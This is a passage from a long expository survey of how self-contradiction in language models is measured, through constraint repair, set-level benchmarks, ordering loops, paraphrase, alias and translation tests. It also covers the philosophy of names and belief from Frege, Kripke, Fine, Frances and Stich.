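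The guessed constraints worked about as well as the handwritten ones. For the larger of two Macaw models, repair with the guessed constraints raised consistency from 87.1% to 94.7%, compared with 93.6% for the handwritten ones. The smaller model started at 83.5%, although Kassner and colleagues had reported 72.5% for a Macaw model of the same size. Mitchell and colleagues count 4,060 constraints in the BeliefBank data, while Kassner and colleagues count 2,612, which may explain some of the difference. Violation rates are hard to compare across studies, even for the same model.

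In *Language Models with Rationality*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023) had the model supply its own rules. Their system, REFLEX, starts with a multiple-choice question, such as whether giraffes or spiders give live birth. The model they tested answered yes for both. REFLEX prompts the model for reasons, then prompts it to judge whether each reason is true and whether the reasons support the answer. For spiders, the model's reasons were that rodents give live birth and that a spider is a rodent. REFLEX repeats this process for each reason, building a network that averages over 350 sentences per question, and then repairs the network with MaxSAT.

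Before repair, the model's consistency was between 85.7% and 88.2% on three sets of questions, so it broke roughly one applicable rule in eight. These violations are better evidence of self-contradiction than a broken rule about dogs' tails, because the model itself had endorsed many of the rules. The testers supplied others, such as the rule that a sentence and its negation should not both be true. Repair raised consistency to about 96% and changed accuracy by no more than one percentage point.

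A model's own rules can be bad. The model took the premises "some people don't mind not moving for an hour" and "breathing is a kind of movement" and concluded that some people don't mind not breathing for an hour. Someone can accept both premises and reject the conclusion without making a logical mistake, because a person can keep still in the ordinary sense while breathing.

Applying the rule about negation requires no knowledge of animals, so researchers often test it directly. The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) describes work by Ghosh and colleagues on the logical consistency of models used for fact-checking. Meta's Llama 2 70B answered "true" both to "Is an albatross an organism?" and to "Is an albatross not an organism?" These answers may not contradict each other, because English speakers often reply "yes" to a negative question when they mean that the positive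 sentence is true. Asking the model to judge the statement "an albatross is not an organism" would remove most of the doubt.

### Why whole sets score lower than single answers

Newer tests tend to score whole sets of related questions. *Logical Consistency Under Pressure* (2026) introduced ConsistencyBench, which groups 1,904 questions into 493 sets with logically connected answers. A model would contradict itself, for example, if it accepted "if it is raining, the ground is wet" but rejected the contrapositive, "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining". The sets cover six categories of formal and common-sense reasoning, and the testers supplied the logical connections. GPT-4.1 did best of the eighteen models tested, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. It answered 83.0% of the single questions correctly, but its answers were consistent in only 46.7% of the sets. The gap between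 these two scores ranged from 36 to 57 percentage points across the models.

Simple arithmetic may explain most of this gap. ConsistencyBench has just under four questions per set. If a set passes only when all its answers are right, and errors fall at random, a model that gets 83% of questions right will pass about 47% of its four-question sets (0.83⁴ ≈ 0.47), which is almost exactly GPT-4.1's score.

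With the same number of errors, 83% of sets would pass if the errors were concentrated in as few sets as possible, but only 32% would if each error fell in a different set. A model with coherent but false beliefs should make errors in clusters, because a model that treats dolphins as fish will get several dolphin questions wrong together. GPT-4.1's score shows no obvious sign of such clusters. The calculation is rough, since sets differ in size and questions differ in difficulty. If sets with mutually consistent wrong answers also passed, random errors would leave at least 47% of sets consistent, and GPT-4.1's result would look slightly worse.

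The same study tested a repair method that uses NLI to find and correct contradictions between answers. Across 17 models, it raised the share of consistent sets by 6.6 percentage points on average, and by 19.7 points for GPT-4o. Single-answer accuracy rose by 2.8 points on average, but most of the gap remained.

Scoring by correctness can also count answers as inconsistent when they don't contradict each other. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, a model passes a family of five questions only if it gets all five right. On questions about "every" and "some", GPT-5.4 passed 92% of families in its ordinary mode and 20% when the testers had it reason at length. When reasoning at length, it wrongly answered "cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 questions. A model that answers yes to one question and "cannot be determined" to an equivalent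 one treats the two differently, but it hasn't denied anything it affirmed. Across the full test, the best model, o4-mini, passed 96.9% of families.

*Entailment Closure Failures in Large Language Models* counts a failure only when a model affirms the premises in separate questions and then denies a conclusion that follows from them. Across its 3,200 groups of questions, seven models had failure rates of 17% to 58%. Taking a majority vote over repeated answers and restating the premises before the final question roughly halved the rate for the best models. However, restating the premises makes the test easier, because the model no longer has to supply them itself.

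Models' scores depend heavily on the task. *LogiConBench* (2026) reports that leading models exceed 95% on earlier tests of logical consistency. On its own hardest task, finding every consistent way to label a list of statements true or false, the best of 14 models got 34% exactly right. The statements are not things the model has asserted, though, so this task measures skill at logic puzzles.

*Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (2026), one of the more recent tests, checked whether models follow medical experts' rules for judging the risk of bias in clinical trials, meaning the chance that a trial's design distorted its results. Reviewers answer detailed questions and combine the answers into broader judgements. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 45.1% of cases fully consistent from start to finish, followed among the large developers' main models by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 29.9% and GPT 5.1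 at 23.8%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89.0% on the detailed level, 99.6% on the overall level and only 46.8% on the level between them, so its failures came almost entirely from that middle level, although the paper attributes the low scores to small errors that build up. These failures show that the model does not follow the experts' method, but they are contradictions only if the model accepts that method.

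### Letting a solver check everything together

Checking constraints one at a time can miss a conflict that involves many answers. Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, wrote 390 "case files", each a short set of facts and rules about something like a schedule or an investigation, with five to eight questions. The model labels each queried statement as entailed by the file, contradicted by it, or unknown. A solver program then checks whether the file and all the model's commitments could be true together. An "unknown" label adds no commitment, so a lack of belief doesn't count as a denial.

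When the solver finds a conflict, it identifies a group of commitments that cannot all be true, and the model revises one or more of them. This raised the share of consistent case files from 56% to 94%. The share of "unknown" answers stayed between 17% and 19%, so the improvement did not come from models answering "unknown" more often.

The method has a weakness because the solver's check, though exact, applies only to logical formulas, and the model itself translates its answers into those formulas. One permitted repair is to keep the answer and weaken the formula, which can remove a conflict from the solver's records without changing the answers the user sees. *LogicVault* reports 78% fewer contradictions across six models with a similar system that stores formulas between questions, but that system also depends on translating each response correctly.

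### Putting things in order

Questions about order need fewer outside rules. If A came before B and B came before C, the meaning of "before" implies that A came before C. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* used this rule to test twelve models on the dates of artworks and historical figures, and on the positions of American cities and states.

The testers asked about every pair of items in both directions and, for each answer, drew an arrow from the earlier item to the later one. If the answers are consistent, the items can be lined up with every arrow pointing forward. A loop, such as A before B, B before C and C before A, makes this impossible. A program looks for the order with the fewest backward arrows, and the inconsistency score is based on that number. Finding the true minimum is too slow in general, so the score may be too high. A model that always answered "before"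 would score 100%, because it would put A before B and B before A for every pair.

On twenty artworks, DeepSeek-R1 scored 3.7% and GPT-4o 4.2%, while some smaller models scored over 50%. The highest score was 89.7%, from a 16-billion-parameter DeepSeek model comparing how far east American states lie. This was partly an arithmetic problem, since western longitudes are negative and models often misjudged which of two negative numbers was larger. These tests come close to measuring self-contradiction itself, because the tester can find a loop without checking dates or maps.

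For the study's questions about family trees and fictional maps, the testers instead gave the models enough information to work out every answer and measured the share of wrong answers. Some of those errors did conflict with each other. For example, DeepSeek-R1 made one person in the family tree both a great-grandfather and a grandmother.

The testers also gave the models contradictory descriptions of a map and asked them either to work out where two places lay or to point out the inconsistency. The results hardly match the models' own consistency:

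| Model | Inconsistency in its own answers about artworks | Contradictory descriptions noticed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.7% | 58.4% |
| GPT-4o | 4.2% | 15.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8.4% | 38.2% |
| o4-mini | 14.7% | 99.0% |
| o1-mini | 21.9% | 91.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.9% | 9.5% |

GPT-4o rarely contradicted itself about artworks but missed most of the contradictions in the map descriptions, while o1-mini often contradicted itself about artworks but caught most of the contradictions in the descriptions. A model can give consistent answers about artworks just by remembering dates well, but spotting a contradictory map takes several steps of reasoning, which o1-mini and o4-mini are better at. The comparison is limited because all the map descriptions were contradictory, so a model that always answered "inconsistent" would have scored 100%.

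*Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026) drew more natural test material from fact-checking datasets. It combined claims with evidence that contradicts them, and had models remove claims until the rest could all be true. Because the contradictions come from the data, this test also measures whether a model notices conflicts rather than whether its own beliefs conflict.

### Translating moral advice into logic

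The answers in these tests are mostly a word or two long, whereas moral advice runs to paragraphs and takes far more judgement to turn into formulas. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) gave three small open models four moral dilemmas. For each dilemma, they wrote three prompts in the style of each of three schools of ethics: deontology, which judges acts by rules and duties, utilitarianism, which judges them by their effects on well-being, and virtue ethics, which looks at character. Human annotators and agents based on Google's Gemini translated the replies into modal logic, which extends ordinary logic with symbols for "necessarily", "possibly" and "it is obligatory that". The researchers then compared each pair of replies within each set of three prompts.

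The highest rate of contradiction for any of the four dilemmas was 78%, when seven of nine pairs of replies to deontology-style prompts contradicted each other. In that dilemma, a woman with late-stage dementia asks where her husband is, and her child says that he is at the shop, although he died years ago. Over all four dilemmas, 9 of 36 pairs were contradictory for deontology and 7 of 36 for utilitarianism.

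The worked example for the dementia case is not a contradiction under the syntactic criterion. Llama wrote in one reply that whether the choice is right depends on motivations and consequences, and in another that it depends on weighing honesty against the need to protect the mother from harm. The translators turned both into "if and only if" statements about when the choice is right, which together imply that the first condition holds exactly when the second does. Nokhiz and colleagues object that the two conditions differ in meaning, since one describes the situation and the other states an obligation. But statements with different meanings can both be true, and these two are true if both conditions hold and the choice is right.

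In the utilitarian example, the formulas conflict because of how the replies were translated. The dilemma is how to divide money between busy and quiet libraries. One reply calls giving money to the smaller branches "morally justifiable" and "morally correct", which the translators wrote as "obligatory". Another reply says that favouring the busy branches could be justifiable. Making the first choice obligatory forbids the second, but the replies are compatible if the first choice is merely a good option.

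The two prompts also differed in their facts. In one, money for small rural branches would do more good than extra convenience in the city, while in the other, dividing the money evenly would reduce library use overall. A consistent utilitarian would therefore give different advice in each.

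## Do beliefs contradict when they use two names for one thing?

Most of the tests above use one name for each thing, so "a dolphin" means the same in every question. A believer who has two names for one thing is harder to judge. Under the referential criterion, the short Twain list is contradictory even if the believer has never heard of the pen name.

Many philosophers find this too harsh. Someone who has read *Huckleberry Finn* and has also heard of a riverboat pilot called Samuel Clemens could accept both sentences on the list, however carefully they thought. Whether their beliefs contradict each other depends on what a name adds to the content of a belief.

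### Frege's puzzle

The ancient Greeks had two names for the planet Venus. They called it Hesperus when it shone in the evening and Phosphorus when it shone before dawn. In 1892 the German logician Gottlob Frege asked why these two sentences differ:

- Hesperus is Hesperus.
- Hesperus is Phosphorus.

"Hesperus is Hesperus" and "Hesperus is Phosphorus" are both true, and both state that Venus is Venus. Yet anyone can know the first without looking at the sky, whereas people had to study the sky to learn the second. On the Millian view, named after John Stuart Mill, a name contributes only the thing it names to a sentence's meaning. The two sentences should then mean the same, and it is hard to see how one of them could tell anyone something new.

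Frege answered that a name has a sense as well as a reference. The reference is the thing named, and the sense is the way the name presents it. "Hesperus" presents Venus as a light in the evening sky, and "Phosphorus" presents it as a light in the morning sky. He held that senses make up the content of a sentence, so someone can believe that Hesperus is visible in the evening and deny that Phosphorus is, without denying what they believe.

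The distinction also explains why swapping names can make a belief report false. "Alex believes that Hesperus is visible in the evening" may be true even if the same report with "Phosphorus" is false. According to Frege, a name after "believes that" refers to its usual sense instead of its usual bearer, so the two names refer to different things in these reports.

It is often hard to say what a name's sense is. Hesperus and Phosphorus are convenient examples because each name goes with a time of day. *A Puzzle About Belief* (Kripke, 1979) points out that most people who have heard of Cicero could say only that he was a famous Roman orator, and would say the same, if anything, about "Tully", another name for him. Many people would describe both Richard Feynman and Murray Gell-Mann as "a leading theoretical physicist", yet could still wonder whether they were the same person. If a name's sense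 is the description a speaker would give, "Cicero" and "Tully" have the same sense for such people, and a difference in sense can't explain why one of them might accept "Cicero was bald" and reject "Tully was bald".

### Kripke's puzzle

Philosophers had often used a case like this against the Millian view. Jones sincerely accepts "Cicero was bald" and "Tully was not bald". If the names were interchangeable in belief reports, Jones would believe both that Cicero was bald and that Cicero was not bald. But Jones could be a brilliant logician and still find nothing wrong with accepting both sentences, so the names do not seem interchangeable.

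Kripke's response was to reach the same uncomfortable result without swapping any names. The argument uses two principles that people rely on, usually without noticing, when they report beliefs:

- **Disquotation:** if a normal speaker of a language sincerely accepts a sentence after reflection, the speaker has the belief that the sentence expresses.
- **Translation:** if a sentence is true in one language, any translation of it into another language is true there.

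"Normal", "sincerely" and "after reflection" exclude people who misuse the words, lie or speak carelessly.

Pierre grows up in France speaking only French, and hears that London is beautiful. Later he moves to a shabby part of London and learns English from his neighbours, without a dictionary or a teacher who knows French. He never realises that the city around him is the one he used to hear about. The argument runs as follows:

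1. Pierre sincerely accepts "Londres est jolie".
2. By disquotation in French, "Pierre croit que Londres est jolie" is true.
3. By translation, Pierre believes that London is pretty.
4. Pierre also sincerely accepts "London is not pretty".
5. By disquotation in English, Pierre believes that London is not pretty.

It is hard to solve the puzzle by denying that Pierre still believes that London is pretty. He had that belief before he moved, like any other French speaker who said the same, and he insists that he hasn't changed his mind. It is also hard to deny that he believes that London is not pretty, because he speaks English just as his neighbours do, and they have that belief. If an electric shock wiped out his French and his memories of France, he would be exactly like them, and a shock that only destroys memories can't give anyone a new belief. Denying that he has either belief runs into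 both problems.

The remaining possibility is that Pierre has contradictory beliefs. Kripke finds this no better, because Pierre might be a leading logician who would never let a contradiction pass. Pierre "lacks information, not logical acumen", Kripke writes, so as long as he thinks that "Londres" and "London" name two cities, he cannot work out by reasoning alone that one of his beliefs is false.

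Ordinary reasoning fits the case badly. Suppose instead that Pierre had accepted, in French, only that if New York is pretty, London is too. That belief and his English belief that London is not pretty together imply that New York is not pretty. But he would be wrong to draw that conclusion, because as far as he knows, the two beliefs are about different cities.

In another variation, Pierre thinks he has seen too little of London to judge it, so he neither accepts nor rejects "London is pretty". A stronger form of disquotation adds that a speaker who has nothing to hide and doesn't accept a sentence doesn't believe what it says. Observers who apply this principle contradict themselves, because they conclude from Pierre's English that he does not believe that London is pretty and from his French that he does.

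Kripke agrees that Pierre thinks the city he calls "Londres" is pretty and the city he calls "London" is not, but this leaves open whether Pierre believes that London is pretty. Looking for different descriptions behind the names doesn't settle the question either, because Pierre might have learned in both languages that the city is the capital of England and contains Buckingham Palace. He could still think there were two cities if he supposed that "Angleterre" and "England" were different countries and that "le Palais de Buckingham" was another palace.

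Anyone who tried to avoid the puzzle by forbidding the translation of "Londres" as "London" would also have to forbid translating "lapin" as "rabbit", because Pierre could learn those words separately and take them to name two similar species. Even forbidding such translations would not remove the puzzle, as Kripke's last case shows.

Peter hears of Paderewski, a famous pianist, and accepts "Paderewski had musical talent". Later he hears of Paderewski, a Polish prime minister. Peter doubts that politicians are musical, so he assumes that these are two men with the same name and accepts "Paderewski had no musical talent". In fact they were the same man. Disquotation alone implies that Peter believes both that Paderewski had musical talent and that Paderewski had none.

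This case needs only one language and one name, which makes it a problem for the syntactic criterion too. Peter's store contains a sentence and its negation, so it is contradictory in form. Checking the reference resolved the case of the two bank branches, but it doesn't help here because both of Peter's sentences are about the same man.

Kripke offers no solution. He concludes only that Jones's case cannot show that the Millian view is wrong, because the same trouble arises without it. Sider sets out the two arguments in *Kripke's Puzzle About Belief* and notes that their first four lines are nearly parallel. Ordinary translation can even seem to support swapping names. Hebrew has two names for Germany, "Ashkenaz" and "Germaniah", while English has one. Someone could translate a Hebrew belief report containing "Ashkenaz" into English, then translate it back with "Germaniah". If each translation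 preserves truth, then replacing "Ashkenaz" with "Germaniah" in the original report does too.

### How Millians, Fregeans and Fine reply

Nathan Salmon and Scott Soames defend the Millian view. Foster, in *A Puzzle About Kripke's Puzzle*, quotes Salmon's thesis that an ordinary name contributes only its bearer to the proposition a sentence expresses. "Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn*" and "Samuel Clemens wrote *Huckleberry Finn*" therefore have the same content. But a person can grasp that content in two ways without realising it is the same, much as someone can meet a neighbour in costume and not recognise him. Salmon calls these ways of grasping a content guises. To believe something is to accept it under at least one guise, so a person can believe something and still reject it under another guise. On this view, Peter's beliefs about Paderewski do contradict each other, but he is not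 irrational, because he could not discover the contradiction by reflection.

This reply keeps disquotation and easily explains how people who know very different things about Twain can agree about him. But it also implies that some odd belief reports are true. *Contradictory Belief and Epistemic Closure Principles* (Frances, 1999) uses the example of Lois Lane, who believes that Superman can fly but doesn't know that he is Clark Kent. On the Millian view, Lois also believes that Clark Kent can fly, although she would deny it. Millians reply that reporting her belief in those words would be inappropriate, because people would expect her to accept the sentence "Clark Kent can fly", but that the report can still be true.

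Fregeans can accept the more natural answer, that Lois has no such belief. Her beliefs about Superman differ in content from her beliefs about Kent, which explains why she is rational and why she expects Superman, but not Kent, to fly to her rescue. Peter's case is harder because he has only one name. Fregeans reply that he uses "Paderewski" with two senses, as if it were two names with the same spelling, so he doesn't deny the same thing he affirms.

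Pierre's belief in two Buckingham Palaces suggests that these senses can't simply be descriptions. Some later Fregeans compare a sense to a mental file, in which a thinker collects information about what seems to be one thing. On this view, Peter has two files on Paderewski, whatever they contain. Graeme Forbes argues in a 1994 paper (abstract in the Logic Museum's bibliography) that the puzzle is only about the difficulty others have in reporting a confused person's beliefs, and that a new Fregean account can best solve it.

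Private senses make it harder to explain how two people can believe the same thing. Frances points out that Frege treated Pythagoras's theorem as a single thought that many people share, even if they conceive of triangles differently. Kripke adds that if Jones gives "Cicero" a private sense, other people can't use the name to report what Jones believes. But the usual argument for Frege's view starts with a report of this kind.

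On Kit Fine's relational view, using one name twice can differ in meaning from using two names for the same thing, even though each name alone contributes only its bearer, as Millians believe. Someone who understands "Twain was a pilot and Twain was a writer" cannot sensibly ask whether the pilot and the writer are the same man, but someone who understands "Twain was a pilot and Clemens was a writer" can. Fine calls uses of names "coordinated" when they present their object as the same, as the two uses of "Twain" do but "Twain" and "Clemens" do not.

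On this view, two thoughts contradict each other only if they present their object as the same and one attributes to it something the other denies. Peter's thoughts about Paderewski don't contradict each other, even though he uses one name, because he does not connect what he heard on the two occasions. An observer can truly report either belief alone. Reporting both together is more likely to mislead, because the observer's two uses of "Paderewski" present him as the same man, and listeners will assume that Peter's do too.

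Wezenberg (2014), in *The Content and Nature of Thought*, argues that the relational view is the only adequate theory of content for Fodor's language of thought. If the relational view is right, a belief store needs to contain more than sentences. A list that gives the reference of every word would still leave out the connections between the words, so two people with the same list could differ in whether they contradict themselves.

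### Rational believers who miss what follows

Kripke's puzzle also casts doubt on a closure principle about knowledge, on which rational people who know one thing, know that it entails another, and consider the two together are in a position to know the second. Frances argues that this principle fails, though it seems obvious.

The example is about another man called Peter, who has heard of the philosopher of mathematics Geoffrey Hellman and thinks that Hellman lives in St Paul. Later Peter learns that a pianist called Hellman lives in Minneapolis. The pianist is the philosopher, but Peter takes them for two people. By disquotation, he believes all of these:

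- Hellman lives in Minneapolis.
- If Hellman lives in Minneapolis, then Minneapolis is home to a philosopher of mathematics.
- Minneapolis is not home to a philosopher of mathematics.

These have the form {p, if p then q, not q}, like the earlier sentences about the rain and the cancelled match. Peter knows that p and that if p then q, and he knows that these together entail q. But he would be irrational to add q to his beliefs, since he firmly believes "not q". His confusion about Hellman would not excuse him, because neither q nor "not q" mentions Hellman.

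Frances concludes that the closure principle is false. So is the principle that a fully rational person never consciously believes something and its negation. Both seem plausible because people expect to be able to tell, by reflection alone, how their own beliefs are logically related. They can't always do so. Someone who knows only that einsteinium is an element and that fermium is an element might wonder whether these are two beliefs or one, since chemists have sometimes given an element two names. (They are different elements.)

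A critic could reject disquotation here and deny that Peter has any such beliefs about Hellman. Frances replies by supposing that Peter knew Hellman as a neighbour in 1970 and heard him play at a recital in 1998 without recognising him. The critic would then have to accept either that Peter had no beliefs about Hellman during those 28 years or that he lost them all by going to the recital, and neither is believable.

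A better objection is that closure holds for the contents of Peter's thoughts, which belief reports describe too coarsely. If "Hellman" has two senses for him, he doesn't believe both p and "if p then q" with the same p. Frances replies that people can explain Peter's behaviour without this extra kind of content, by saying that he thinks Hellman the philosopher isn't Hellman the pianist. But Frances also explains why Peter doesn't make the inference by saying that his beliefs belong to two separate conceptions of Hellman. That is close to what the critics mean by a difference in content, so the two sides mostly agree about what is happening in Peter's mind and disagree mainly about whether to call his beliefs contradictory.

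### When do two people have the same belief?

A believer who affirms one claim and denies another contradicts itself only if the two claims are the same. All these disputes therefore depend on when two sentences express the same belief, a question that also arises when the sentences come from two different people.

The wording of an inner sentence doesn't settle which belief it is. Stich (1983), in *Beliefs as Mental Sentences*, tests the view that people share a belief if they have the same inner sentence. He imagines a man called Otto, who has a tiny screen in his head that displays his beliefs in English. Whenever snow falls around him, the screen displays "It's raining". It also displays "Rain is white", and Otto expresses the belief about the weather by saying "Es schneit", German for "it's snowing". Otto plainly believes that it is snowing, despite the words on the screen.

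A more plausible standard is to compare which perceptions produce inner sentences, how those sentences combine with other mental states, and what behaviour they lead to. Stich calls this a narrow causal account, and argues in *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief* that it ignores differences that matter to most people. Tom, a young man today, knows a few facts about Dwight Eisenhower, whom he has only heard people call "Ike". Dick, in Victorian England, has heard the same few facts about an imaginary public figure who was also called "Ike". Each says that Ike was a politician who played a lot of golf. Their inner sentences work in the same way, but most people Stich asked said that the two men had different beliefs. If Tom said that Ike played golf and Dick said that Ike didn't, they would not be contradicting each other.

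Sameness of reference separates Tom's belief from Dick's, but it counts a belief about Twain as the same as one about Clemens, even when the believer would answer questions about them differently. The case of Mrs T, a former employee of Stich's family, is also a problem for it. As a young woman, she was shocked by the assassination of President William McKinley in 1901. In old age she gradually lost her memory, although her reasoning still seemed sharp. A few weeks before her death, Stich asked her what had happened to McKinley, and she said he was assassinated. She could not say whether he was alive or dead. She no longer knew what an assassination was or what it was to die, but when asked again about McKinley, she gave the same answer.

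Nearly everyone Stich told about the case judged that Mrs T no longer believed that McKinley was assassinated. By the narrow causal standard she still believed it, because if her illness had only erased her other beliefs, restoring them would have let the remaining sentence combine with them in the usual way. Reference doesn't explain the judgment either, since she was presumably still talking about McKinley, though she had lost the knowledge that gave the sentence a point.

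Stich therefore replaces sameness of belief with similarity. According to *A Content Theory of Belief*, someone who says "Mrs T believes that McKinley was assassinated" is comparing Mrs T's state with the one that would normally cause the speaker to say "McKinley was assassinated" sincerely. The two states can be similar in their causal role, the beliefs that surround them, and what they refer to. The context determines how much each similarity matters. Quiz-show producers choosing a question for a child called Alice might say that she knows that E = mc², because she can recite it. If they needed her to solve a physics problem with it, they would say that she doesn't know it. On this account, Mrs T's state gradually became less like the belief that McKinley was assassinated, and there was no moment at which she stopped believing it.

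Stich gathered these judgements informally, but Hewson studied the everyday concept of belief experimentally and found that it fits a narrow account better. The reaction to Tom and Dick may therefore be less typical than Stich thought.

If similarity is the right standard, contradiction is also a matter of degree. Suppose Mrs T had also said that McKinley was alive. Her two sentences could not both be true, but it would be odd to call her beliefs contradictory, because she barely had the belief that he was assassinated.

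### The verdicts on Twain

Suppose a believer accepts both sentences in the short Twain list and doesn't know that Twain was Clemens. In the table below, "irrational" means that the believer could have found the conflict by reasoning carefully from their own beliefs. The last column is about two sentences: "Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn*", which the believer accepts, and "Samuel Clemens wrote *Huckleberry Finn*", which the believer denies. They count as differently believed only if they have the same content.

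| View | Contradictory? | Irrational? | Differently believed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millian | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fregean | No | No | No, because the contents differ |
| Fine's relational view | No | No | Yes, because each sentence taken alone has the same content |
| Sameness of inner sentence | No | No | No, because the inner sentences differ |
| Stich's similarity of content | To a degree that depends on the context | No | To a degree that depends on the context |

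On every view, at least one of the believer's two sentences is false. Fregeans and Fine accept this but deny that the believer has contradicted themselves.

The longer Twain list also includes "Mark Twain is Samuel Clemens", so Fregeans and Fine can agree with Millians that it is contradictory. A believer who considers all three sentences together and keeps them is irrational. To show that someone has reasoned badly about Twain, a tester therefore has to ask both who wrote the book and whether Twain was Clemens. In the Paderewski case, Peter would agree that Paderewski is Paderewski, so the tester has to ask him whether the pianist was the prime minister.

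## Does a model's answer change when only the name, wording or language changes?

A tester can ask a model about the same fact twice, changing only the name (such as "Mark Twain" to "Samuel Clemens"), the wording or the language. Conflicting answers are a sign of bad reasoning only if the model accepts that both questions are about the same thing, and few studies check this.

### Paraphrases as a test of belief

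In 2021, Elazar and colleagues published ParaRel, a collection of factual statements, each worded in several ways with a gap for the model to fill. They found that rewording a statement could change the model's answer. They measured consistency as the share of paraphrase pairs for which a model gives the same answer.

Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021), in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, used this score to ask whether models have beliefs at all. They think having beliefs is a matter of degree, and they treat stable answers under paraphrase as one sign of belief. If a model names one team when asked "Player Ali Kanaan plays for what team?" and another when asked "What team is Ali Kanaan associated with?", it doesn't seem to have a settled belief about Kanaan's team.

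Their models, which were tiny by today's standards, gave the same answer for 69.5% of pairs like this one, but for only 25.8% of pairs built from a large database of facts. Those paraphrases also changed people's names, for example from "Mary Good" to "Mary Lowe Good", and some of the questions had several right answers. Mary Good won more than one award, so a model that named a different one each time would count as inconsistent even though both answers were correct.

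Correct answers were more stable. On questions like the one about Kanaan, the models repeated their answer for 91.8% of pairs when it was right and 61.4% when it was wrong.

Wording seems to matter less in more recent models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One version of each question followed the article's wording closely and another was more natural. Wording had no significant effect in 104 statistical comparisons. But these compared overall performance, so facts that a model recalled in only one wording could have cancelled out facts it recalled only in the other.

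### Names from Wikipedia

Changing the name can cause more problems. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) took alternative names from Wikipedia's redirects, which send a reader who looks up "NYT" to the article on *The New York Times*. Some redirects don't give another name for the same thing. For example, a book's title may lead to the article on its author. Many redirects are labelled by type, such as "initialism", "birth name" or "misspelling", so the team kept only 33 types that clearly give another name for the same thing. They also removed names that matched another entry in the Wikidata database.

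They then wrote questions about 14,672 facts, using the article's title in one version and a redirect name in another. Pythia-12B, an open model from 2023, correctly answered that David Guetta is a DJ, but answered "actor" when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back.

The study counts a pair of answers as consistent if both are right or both are wrong, even if the wrong answers differ. A model that knew nothing would therefore be perfectly consistent. To deal with this, Nishida and colleagues separate the pairs by whether the model was right under the article's title. Their pilot test of Pythia-12B, on 14,489 pairs from an older set of questions, shows why this matters:

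| | Right under the other name | Wrong under the other name |
|---|---|---|
| Right under the article's title | 4,285 | 2,821 |
| Wrong under the article's title | 608 | 6,775 |

The model was right under only one of the two names in 23.7% of pairs. That figure is low partly because the model was wrong under both names in nearly half of the pairs. Of the 7,106 questions it got right under the article's title, it got 39.7% wrong under the other name.

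In 608 pairs, the other name worked better. In a similar example from the main study, Pythia-12B answered that José García Castro played baseball, but correctly answered "soccer" when the question called him Pepillo II.

The effect of a new name depended on the type of change. Across the 13 models in the main study, the order was as follows:

- **Spelling variants** (4,928 pairs), such as "J M Coetzee" for "J. M. Coetzee", disrupted answers least.
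- **Common errors** (2,884 pairs), such as "Christian Ronaldo" for "Cristiano Ronaldo", generally came in between.
- **Alternative names and abbreviations** (8,667 pairs) disrupted answers most. Initialisms such as "NYT" were especially hard. Longer versions of a name caused less trouble, perhaps because they often contain parts of the usual one.

Larger models were usually more consistent. The only commercial model tested was GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about today's best models.

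Some of the changed answers may not conflict, because the model may have taken the alternative name to mean a different person. Nishida and colleagues' alternative names include surnames and given names, which more than one person can share. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) points out that "Obama" can refer to Barack or Michelle.

The team also examined whether models store facts separately under each name. For ten models with public training data, they counted how often the names appeared in that text. A model's accuracy with a name depended both on how common that name was and on how often the text mentioned the person or thing under any name. If facts were stored separately, only the name's own frequency should matter. For Pythia-12B and the redirect names, accuracy had a correlation of 0.146 with total mentions after adjustment for the name's own frequency, and 0.064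 with the name's own frequency after adjustment for total mentions. Both correlations are weak, but they suggest that some of what a model learns under one name carries over to others.

### Letting the model write the second version

A model may fail Nishida and colleagues' test simply because it never learned that Jack Back is David Guetta. Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024), in *From Form(s) to Meaning*, avoid this problem by having the model write the second version of each question itself. When the model translates a question into German, it in effect treats the two versions as equivalent, and the test checks only whether it answers both the same way. Kripke's Pierre would not fail such a test over London, because he would not translate "Londres" as "London".

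The method is called multisense consistency, after Frege's senses, although Ohmer and colleagues use "sense" loosely for any way of expressing a content. It has four steps:

1. Ask the model questions x₁, ..., xₙ and record its responses r₁, ..., rₙ.
2. Have the model paraphrase or translate each question, which gives x₁*, ..., xₙ*.
3. Ask the model these new questions and record its responses r₁*, ..., rₙ*.
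4. Compare each pair of responses and take the average:

C = (1/n) × [f(r₁, r₁*) + ... + f(rₙ, rₙ*)]

Here f is a rule that gives 1 if two responses agree and 0 if they don't. If the responses agree for eight questions out of ten, C is 0.8. For translations, f has to count "yes" and the German "ja" as the same. C doesn't depend on whether the responses are correct. A model that gives Morocco's capital as "Marrakesh" in English and "Marrakesch" in German is consistent, even though both answers are wrong because the capital is Rabat.

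Ohmer and colleagues tested a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 in five languages. The model often gave inconsistent answers to its own paraphrases and translations of questions, even on simple facts. After further checks, they concluded that the model's understanding of a task varied with how the task was expressed.

That model is long out of date, but researchers can run the same test on its successors. The method tends to leave out the names most likely to change a model's answer, because a model is unlikely to replace "David Guetta" with "Jack Back" unless it already connects the two.

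*Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* (2026) uses a model's own translations for training instead of testing. The training pushes the answers in each language towards the combined answers from all languages. Using the model's own translations avoids adding knowledge from an outside translation system.

### The same fact in another language

Other tests use ready-made translations. Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Fact-Checking*, had eight open models judge the same 1,500 claims in eight languages. On average, the models misjudged 15.7% of the claims in another language after judging them correctly in English. They had to choose "true" or "false", so in each of these cases a model affirmed a claim in one language and denied it in the other. Some of the denials may have been guesses, because "I don't know" was not an option.

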